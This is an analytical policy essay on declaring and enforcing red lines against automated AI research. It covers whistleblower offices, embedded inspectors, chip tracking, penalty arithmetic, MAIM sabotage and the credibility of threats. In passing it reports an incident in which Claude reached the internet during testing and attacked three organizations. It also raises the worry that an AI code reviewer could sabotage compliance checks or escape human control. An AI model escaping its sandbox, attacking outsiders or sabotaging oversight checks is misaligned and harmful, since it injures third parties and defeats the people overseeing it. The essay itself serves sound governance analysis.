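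AI systems do none of this reliably, and anyone with the model's files can copy them. Secret AI research currently needs both chips and rare experts, but once models can do the research, it will need only the chips. But inspectors can monitor AI systems far more closely than they could ethically monitor people. An AI agent's instructions, code and output all pass through chips, so inspectors with access to those chips can screen all of it.

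Automation therefore makes secret laboratories harder to find, although it makes known ones easier to watch. It also leaves fewer insiders who could give warning just as a developer approaches a red line on automated research. If a project that used to take 500 researchers now takes 20, there are 480 fewer people who might report it.

### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with restrictions on AI research. Eight help find secret projects, twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves to the authorities, five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Within each group, Scher orders the mechanisms by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits.

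Whistleblowers come first among the mechanisms for detecting secret projects. An engineer who works in an office knows about eight chips there that no satellite could pick out. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects because of their tips. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010 and accepts anonymous reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, also relies on whistleblowers, partly because people working on a secret training run may themselves fear the result.

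*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the best evidence on how whistleblowing works in practice. It examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90 percent were insiders, and at least 87 percent seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Half made their first report inside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually reported outside it. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, a range that reflects gaps in the record. Because the lists contain only successful and well-known cases, the study can't show how many people kept quiet, or whether a reward would have changed their minds.

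At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. A delay of up to a year is fairly short for reporting fraud, but it could be too long for a red line on accelerating research.

Rewards on the SEC's model also depend on fines. A company that breaks a purely voluntary promise pays no fine, so the person who exposes it would earn nothing. Where fines exist, they would have to be very large to compete with pay in the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Matching such a bonus at the SEC's rates would require a fine of between $333 million and $1 billion. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage unless the fines are big enough, but always less than the whole fine, because otherwise the company and the whistleblower could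 profit by colluding.

An AI whistleblower office would also need enough staff to read the tips it received. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people.

Someone must then be able to follow up a good tip. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand an inspection of any facility in any other member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this power. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, or governments may be reluctant to make an accusation that would seem false if inspectors found an empty building. Such reluctance would be a serious problem for AI, since people can clear out a few racks of chips in an afternoon.

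### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how reporting channels can break down even when a company has asked outsiders to investigate. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

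OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

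The researchers give a different account. Korbak reported being told, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job." *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

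Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. According to the letter, OpenAI had given Wang access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when Wang asked. Wang later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

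The two sides' published accounts do not settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company with dangerous models must protect its secrets and an audit gives employees many chances to reveal too much. But the effect on other employees could be similar either way, because they know that three colleagues who dealt with sensitive safety matters lost their jobs, and they don't know exactly which acts broke the rules. The three asked OpenAI to clarify how its staff may work with outside safety organizations. A regulator could go further and list what employees may always tell an inspector, whatever company policy says.

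### Inside a known laboratory

Monitoring a declared organization depends less on one person's courage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which the verification authority would provide the auditors.

OpenAI has begun a limited experiment along these lines. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named four outside groups whose staff would work with the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access." NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale,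 said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

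Unlike nuclear inspectors, who work for a regulator, OpenAI's assessors work on terms they agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information before they publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behavior such as deception. The review is useful, but someone who spends six weeks checking those tests is unlikely to notice a change in the pace of research.

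Scher ranks automated code review above human auditors, who can't read everything at a company where AI writes most of the code. An AI system would screen the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and give inspectors only its findings about compliance, to protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the company had submitted all of its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. They would also have to trust that system not to sabotage the check, which is hard to justify if part of the worry is that AI systems are escaping human control.

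Companies could also register research plans before starting work. Scher reasons that a violation would then mean either that the authority had misclassified the plan or that the company had deliberately bypassed the process. A company using salami tactics could no longer use the excuse that nobody noticed where the steps were leading. But research results are hard to predict from a plan, and similar systems, such as ethics review for medical studies, are slow. Scher expects automation to speed up the process.

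A cheaper measure is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company is not doing restricted research. American law already makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher concedes that signatures would not stop a highly competent adversary, though they would increase the number of people who had to lie.

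### Watching the chips

A secret project that has tested an idea on a few chips will eventually want to train a large model with it, and under most monitoring schemes inspectors know about the largest clusters. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on those clusters and look for relevant new methods. This may be the most promising idea in the catalogue, because inspectors would only have to recognize the results of hidden research when someone tries to use them. They would need a good record of what every company already knew, however, and companies guard that information closely. The review would also miss a project whose secret cluster was large enough for the final training run.

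Inspectors could monitor automated research more directly by running classifiers on everything that AI models read and write on declared chips. Many companies already do this to catch prohibited uses of their products. But users can disguise their requests, and running a model takes few chips, so Scher thinks this method would inspire confidence only if it covered almost every relevant cluster.

Tracking newly made chips is the easier part of that task. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Chips already sold are harder to track, and there would be millions of them when any agreement began.

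Scher's last group of mechanisms is partly out of date. It includes preventing the development of models that can do AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5 percent of the training data, but the leading companies already have models that do much of this work. They can still try to keep those models from spreading, though Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state.

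### How much surveillance is too much

The catalogue also includes very intrusive measures, such as polygraphs, sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' computers, and workplaces that ban personal phones. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

The objection seems decisive against a ban on small experiments. A facility with 100 chips uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized commercial customer, and the United States alone has millions of such customers. Inspectors could search many innocent people's premises and still miss most of the banned experiments.

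A limit on large training runs requires far less. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and the most important researchers would fit in a football stadium. Many employers already run monitoring software on work computers, so only the outside oversight would be new. Inspectors could focus on AI agents, since reading everything an agent writes raises fewer objections than reading an engineer's messages. Whistleblower channels and signed statements intrude on hardly anyone. Searches could require specific evidence and, as Scher suggests, approval from an international judge whom the host country had accepted.

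The number of places to watch will probably grow, though. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would need about 1,000 in roughly two years and 100 in roughly four. This could happen sooner if automation speeds up research. A declarer would then have to choose between monitoring many more people and accepting that some developers could cross the line unseen.

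## Choosing a penalty and an assurance

To deter a developer that thinks it could cross a red line undetected, a penalty must be large enough to outweigh the gain even after accounting for the chance that the developer isn't caught. Most penalties now available are too small or may not apply to automated AI research at all.

### How large a penalty has to be

Let *G* be what the target gains by crossing the line, *D* the chance that the declarer detects the crossing, *E* the chance that the declarer then carries out the threat, and *P* what the penalty costs the target. A target that weighs costs and benefits will stay below the line if

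*G* < *D* × *E* × *P*

Suppose the declarer has a 50% chance of detecting a crossing and a 40% chance of acting on one it detects. A target that crosses then has a 20% chance of being penalized. The expected penalty is only a fifth of the full penalty, so the full penalty must be more than five times the gain from crossing to deter it. Both chances are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI laboratories.

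The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros, the maximum is 1.5 billion. At the odds above, the company would expect to pay 300 million, or about two days' sales. If an early lead over its competitors were worth 1 billion euros in profit, the penalty would have to exceed 5 billion to deter it, more than three times the legal maximum. Even if the Commission caught every violation, it would have to impose the full fine more than two-thirds of the time to deter the company.

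The 15-million-euro figure matters only for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would risk no more than 15 million, because the fine depends on present sales. Its gain from automated research would come mostly in the future.

Penalties on individuals differ from company fines because executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Scher thinks an international ban on some AI research could plausibly carry prison sentences. Scher's speculative guess is that effort on frontier research would then fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, depending on how credible enforcement is.

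### Pauses, fines and court orders

The table lists the available penalties in rising order of severity. The timings are rough.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | How fast | Main cost to whoever imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | The company itself | The same day | Lost sales, and ground lost to competitors |
| A fine or market restriction under the AI Act | The European Commission | Many months | European customers may lose a product they use |
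| A court order | A US judge, if Congress passes a law | After an evaluation and a hearing | The government must prove its case in public |
| Refusal of chip licenses | The US government | Quickly for new chips, slowly for a target with a large stock | Lost exports |
| Sabotage | A rival state | Possibly hours, after long preparation | Retaliation, perhaps war |

A company can pause its own work immediately because it needs nobody's permission and already has the evidence. It can resume just as easily.

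The first test of the European penalties concerns the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, and a similar case reported by Anthropic, in which Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August and sent both companies requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. At least five months will have passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the first formal proceedings. If the trend that Jaffe and Sherburn reported holds, models will become roughly three times as efficient at choosing experiments in that time.

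It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If the skeptical lawyers are right, there may be no European penalty for much of what a red line on automated AI research would forbid, since that work happens inside a laboratory before anything goes on sale.

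Restricting a company's access to the European market could cost it far more than a fine. If a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros made a quarter of its sales in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it 12.5 billion euros in sales, more than eight times the maximum fine. But a company that kept its best model for its own research would have no product to withdraw.

Anthropic's own proposal for the United States relies on a court. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's SB 53 (more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage), according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological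 weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. A judge in Washington could then halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The 72-hour deadline is slower than it sounds because it starts only when an assessment ends. The draft, like SB 53, also doesn't count faster research as a harm. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and that it arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Safety advocates raised similar objections, and Anthropic agreed to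 revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Chips and other sanctions

The United States can also withhold chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that one of these laboratories, Moonshot, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

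A delay that long would be a heavy penalty, but a penalty already in force gives the target no reason to comply. Robinson and colleagues point out that states that cross red lines are often under heavy sanctions already, which leaves few painful ones to threaten. Algeria, by contrast, had substantial economic ties with the United States in 1992, when Washington threatened sanctions over a secret reactor. Robinson and colleagues think the threat did much to persuade Algeria to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspections.

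Chinese laboratories are more like a country already under sanctions. Washington restricts their access to chips whether or not they automate their research, so they would gain nothing by holding back. The restriction could support a red line only if Washington offered to relax it for laboratories that complied.

### The threat of sabotage

The harshest penalty on the list is sabotage by rival states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would escalate from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centers,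 and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

They argue that rivals could not risk waiting, because a state that controlled superintelligence alone could dominate everyone else, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Their suggested trigger is an "intelligence recursion," which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. MAIM is therefore a red line on automated AI research, with sabotage as the response.

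Sabotage tries to take away the violator's gain, so it lowers *G* in the condition above. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. A fine leaves the gain in place and raises *P*, which they call deterrence by punishment.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that strategists often consider denial the more stable of the two, but doubts that sabotage could deny enough. After an attack on a training run, developers could resume from an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games that the essay describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The essay concedes that these games are a small sample.

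Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or rivals destroy it. If sabotage works four times out of five, a state that goes ahead still has a one-in-five chance of keeping its program, and stopping would give up that chance. Unless going ahead would also hurt the state in some other way, or stopping would benefit it, the state may as well go ahead.

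Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, it might choose less risky methods than recursion, and its refusal to negotiate would show its rivals what it intended. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage could slow a race, but it falls well short of showing that sabotage would prevent one.

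Sabotage also has a legal problem. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state could treat a rival's pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. But Robinson and colleagues explain that international law traditionally permits force in self-defense only against an armed attack, not to prevent a rival from developing a weapon. If a state broke that rule to punish a rival for crossing a red line, condemnation would shift from the rival to the state that attacked it.

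### A trigger that is hard to see

MAIM's greatest weakness is that a rival state would struggle to tell when recursion had begun. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that intelligence agencies can count chips and data centers, but these counts don't reliably show how close a country is to superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a cheap, capable model that owed much to better algorithms. Analysts who saw China stockpiling chips might conclude that it was racing ahead when it was only building a national cloud service, or they might miss a new model design. The spying needed to avoid such mistakes would look much like an attempt to steal the technology.

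A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. Washington would respond too late if it missed a real recursion, and it might attack a harmless project and provoke retaliation if it imagined one. Each government would also know that the other might attack by mistake, and so might be tempted to attack first.

MIRI adds that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI also thinks a red line at recursion comes too late, because recursion might lead to a decisive advantage before anyone could respond.

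Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, months or years separate recursion from superintelligence. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival seems to want to test the exact threshold. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

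The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. If an attack shut down the power grid, everyone would soon know, and only the response would be uncertain. With automated research, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create the uncertainty, but a policy of early sabotage makes each false alarm more dangerous.

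Better security makes the problem worse. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states would have only missile threats left. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to tighten security when their models cross thresholds the companies have set, and keeping that promise would take away their rivals' less violent options.

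Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts the chance that MAIM would delay AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. The figure is the product of three estimates:

- a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless;
- a 60 percent chance that China would then resort to sabotage;
- a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

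These chances are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The first is also open to dispute. In an earlier critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could get far enough ahead, because the two are probably only months apart.

### A negotiated alternative

MIRI's own proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses triggers that inspectors can count instead of recursion. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Better algorithms could still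 bring progress within those limits, so the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

Under the draft, a government that suspects a violation first asks the other for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the agreement's executive council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the violator to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it can recommend that members disrupt the project. Enforcement could therefore end in sabotage, as it does under MAIM, but a wrongly accused state would have several chances to clear itself first. Hendrycks and Khoja see the two approaches as compatible, because wary rivals would probably not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

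The draft has weaknesses of its own. The council can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft also lets existing models keep running, partly because it was not obvious in August 2025 that they could speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. MIRI warned that once such models existed, governments would have to control their use as well as the training of new ones. Leading laboratories now use AI for much of their research, so an agreement signed today would need those more intrusive controls. MIRI concedes that the political will does not yet exist even for the original version.

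### Why assurance matters as much as the threat

The condition at the start of this section assumed that a target loses nothing by complying. In practice, it might suffer in two ways. Let *F* be the chance that the declarer penalizes it anyway, and *L* what it expects to lose to rivals that carry on. It will then comply only if

*G* + *L* < (*D* × *E* − *F*) × *P*

With *D* × *E* at 0.2, as before, and no losses from complying, the penalty had to exceed five times the gain. If the declarer also penalizes one complying target in ten, the penalty must exceed ten times the gain. If it penalizes one in five, no penalty is large enough, because complying targets are as likely to be penalized as violators and a harsher penalty harms both equally. A trigger that is hard to see therefore weakens the assurance that complying targets will be spared, as well as the threat.

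Fear of rivals also raises the penalty needed. If a laboratory expects to lose as much by stopping as it would gain by crossing the line, the penalty has to be twice as large, even with no false accusations. This is one reason Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and would add better intelligence, continued investment so that neither falls far behind, and AI infrastructure that could survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to discourage conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

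Mazarr's promise never to attack would reassure both sides, but it is unconditional, so a state that made it would give up the option of attacking a rival that crossed a red line. A state that declares a red line and wants to keep that threat should promise only to leave the rival alone as long as the rival stays below the line. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which would give one country absolute dominance, and so sees less need for a threat.

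A promise of restraint after winning the race is even harder to make credible. The United States could promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but Delaney points out that nobody could hold it to that promise once it had overwhelming power. Delaney considers writing the promise into the AI's own rules, so that the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Beijing would have trouble checking that such a rule worked, so it would probably find a limit on what American laboratories build now more reassuring than a promise about what Washington will do later.

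### What an assurance would contain

An assurance should answer the target's specific reasons for doubting that compliance will pay.

| The target's worry | Assurance to a laboratory | Assurance to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment despite compliance | A written list of permitted work, and a hearing before any penalty | No sabotage below the line, and a way to contest an unjustified attack |
| Rivals who carry on | The same limit for every competitor | The same limit for the declarer's own laboratories, open to inspection |
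| Inspectors who leak secrets | Reports that cover only compliance | The same, and a say in who the inspectors are |
| No benefit from stopping | Freedom to keep selling existing models | Access to chips for permitted uses |
| A limit that never ends | A fixed date for review | Agreed conditions for lifting it |

MIRI's draft agreement already contains most of the assurances to states. Both the accused state and its accuser must approve the inspectors, who may report only information relevant to the agreement. A state can file a complaint if others misuse their power to disrupt projects. States can keep using AI chips under supervision, so they have something to lose by crossing the line. The conditions for ending the halt could include a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI under human control.

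A laboratory would also want to know what happens if a competitor crosses the line and nobody stops it. The declarer could promise to release the other laboratories from the limit, but a single violation might then restart the race. The declarer could reduce that danger by letting them go only as far as the violator had, and only after a regulator had confirmed the violation. Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't require a regulator's confirmation, because the company itself decides when it has lost its lead.

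The assurance about rivals would probably require the most from a declaring state. To convince Beijing that American laboratories were also staying below the line, Washington would have to open companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to inspectors Beijing trusted.

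## Making the threat believable

A penalty deters only if the target expects the declarer to impose it. That depends on a choice the declarer would face after a violation, when the threat has already failed and carrying it out would cost something. Let *V* be the value of the interest that enforcement would protect, *B* the price the declarer would pay for backing down, and *C* the cost of enforcing. The declarer will enforce only if

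*V* + *B* > *C*

A target can often make a fair guess at *C*, but *V* is harder to judge because every declarer has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. A government that would never shut down a leading AI laboratory can announce a red line in the same words as one that would.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's (1997) *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* distinguishes two ways to make a threat more believable. Tying hands means raising *B*, as when a leader makes a threat in public and so creates audience costs, the political damage from failing to follow through. Sinking costs means spending something now that the leader can't get back, as when a state mobilizes troops. The money is gone whether or not the declarer enforces, so the expense doesn't affect the later choice. It makes the threat more believable by revealing *V*, because only a declarer who cared a good deal would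 have spent it.

Suppose a regulator would lose 60 by shutting down a violator's research, through things such as lawsuits and lost tax revenue. Stopping the violation is worth 70 to a determined regulator and 30 to a half-hearted one, and the laboratory doesn't know which kind it faces. If the regulator loses nothing by backing down, only a determined one will enforce. But if it publicly promises to enforce and would lose 40 by breaking that promise, even a half-hearted regulator will enforce, since 30 + 40 is more than 60. The laboratory can then expect enforcement from either kind.

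If the regulator spends 40 in advance, by contrast, a laboratory that sees the money spent can infer that the regulator is determined. A half-hearted regulator would never spend 40 to protect something worth 30, even if it were sure the signal would work. Spending only 20 would prove nothing, because a half-hearted regulator might spend that much on a bluff that protected 30. Spending the 40 would not make a half-hearted regulator willing to enforce, because 30 is still less than 60.

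In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing by making a promise if the target complies, whereas sunk costs are lost either way. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war. If the laboratory crosses the line, the half-hearted regulator must choose between enforcing at a net loss of 30 and backing down at a loss of 40. Both are worse than never having made the threat. The regulator should make the threat only if it thinks the laboratory is more likely than not to comply.

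In Fearon's model, no leader bluffs by creating or paying these costs and then giving way. Real leaders sometimes bluff, which Fearon considers a puzzle the model doesn't solve.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two more kinds of cost. A declarer bears installment costs later, whatever it does. It bears reducible costs immediately but recovers part of them if it follows through. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a threat more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. An AI company could create a reducible cost by handing over a deposit that it would get back only by keeping its promise.

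Words alone sometimes carry information. In 1876 Germany told Russia privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that Russia believed the message even though it took no resources to send and had no public audience. Sending it risked damaging Germany's relations with Russia, so Germany had a reason not to bluff. A company that privately warns a regulator about its own models is believable for a similar reason, because it invites restrictions on itself.

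### Do publics punish empty threats?

The best evidence that audience costs exist comes from survey experiments. Michael Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, told American adults about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbor. In one version the U.S. president stayed out, and 33 percent of respondents disapproved. In another the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing, and 49 percent disapproved, although the invasion succeeded in both versions. The 16-point gap is the audience cost. It was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and among people who were active in politics.

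Studies of real crises offer weak support for audience costs, the domestic penalties leaders face for backing down from public threats. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of them. Leaders mostly avoided threats clear enough to trap them. Voters cared more about whether a policy was right than whether it matched the leader's earlier words, and they worried about national honor even when nobody had made a threat. Authoritarian governments that received threats didn't reason about democratic voters as the theory assumes. In *Audience Costs*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that the mechanism was crucial in any of them.

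If audience costs were large, democracies should also make more effective threats than dictatorships, since their leaders answer to voters. Earlier statistical studies seemed to show this. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) found that those studies relied on datasets that contained few actual threats. The datasets also measured success by whether the target responded with force, which is a poor measure because a target that doesn't may be ignoring the demand. In a collection of more than 200 compellent threats, Downes and Sechser found no good evidence that democracies' threats worked better.

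The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Tomz measured how people react when they notice a clear threat followed by a clear retreat, while Snyder and Borghard found that leaders rarely let both happen. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) also found that respondents punished a president much less for an empty threat if the president cited new information to justify backing down. Audience costs are therefore probably real but modest, and a careful leader can avoid most of them. A declarer who wants to rely on them has to state the threat plainly enough that people would notice a retreat, and say in advance which reasons would justify one.

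### Threats that nobody tests

The historical record is also hard to interpret because targets choose which threats to test. Suppose governments draw 100 red lines. Targets find 80 of them convincing and don't cross them, so no crisis occurs. They cross the 20 they doubt, and the governments that drew those lines enforce five. A historian who studied only the crises would find that governments had backed down in 15 of 20 cases, even though 80 of the 100 lines had held.

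The same selection hides audience costs. A leader who would be punished heavily for backing down has good reason not to make a threat that might prove empty. The leaders who do make such threats and back down will then mostly be those who expect little punishment, so the mild punishments they receive are weak evidence of what the others would have suffered.

This is a fair defense of the theory against critics who point out that few leaders have lost office over an empty threat, but a weaker one against Trachtenberg. If a rival government gave way because it thought a president could no longer back down, its internal discussions should contain some trace of that reasoning, and selection doesn't explain why such traces are so scarce.

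### Does a broken threat damage the next one?

In *Reputation and International Politics*, Jonathan Mercer (1996) doubted that retreating from a red line does much harm to a state's reputation, though leaders often justify enforcing one by saying that others are watching. Drawing on psychology and on crises before the First World War, he argued that people tend to attribute behavior they dislike to someone's character and behavior they welcome to circumstances. An adversary welcomes a retreat, so it tends to attribute the retreat to circumstances rather than weakness.

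Daryl Press (2005) reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility*, arguing that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. Press found that Western officials took later Soviet threats over Berlin more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. If past behavior decided credibility, the missed deadline should have led them to take those threats less seriously.

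In *Revisiting Reputation*, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue that critics like Mercer and Press were wrong to look for reputation's effects in what officials discuss during a crisis. Challengers consider reputation when deciding whom to challenge, so once a crisis begins, officials discuss what has changed, such as troop movements, and rarely mention what everyone already knew. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore studied which countries faced challenges, and found that those that had backed down were much more likely to face new ones. This doesn't prove that backing down invites challenges, because some other cause, such as hidden weakness, could produce both. Trager also thinks the diplomatic record shows that states value a reputation for keeping their commitments.

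The two sides are partly answering different questions. Reputation may have little effect on how a crisis ends but a considerable effect on whether one begins. The second effect matters more to a regulator, because if it lets one laboratory cross a line without penalty, others may follow, and it would then have to restrain several companies instead of one.

To learn which public statements adversaries believe, Roseanne McManus (2017), in *Statements of Resolve*, compared American presidents' statements during international disputes with how the disputes turned out. Firm statements helped most when the president seemed able to act on them, which required both military means and enough freedom from opponents at home. An AI regulator that threatens to halt a training run will likewise be more convincing if it already has the legal power, the technical staff and a legislature that won't intervene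 to save the company, and stronger language can't make up for lacking these.

### The promise to pause

A company that sets a red line for itself enforces it by pausing its own work. In that case, *V* is the value the company places on the safety gained, *C* is the sales and lead it gives up, and *B* is what it would lose by breaking its word.

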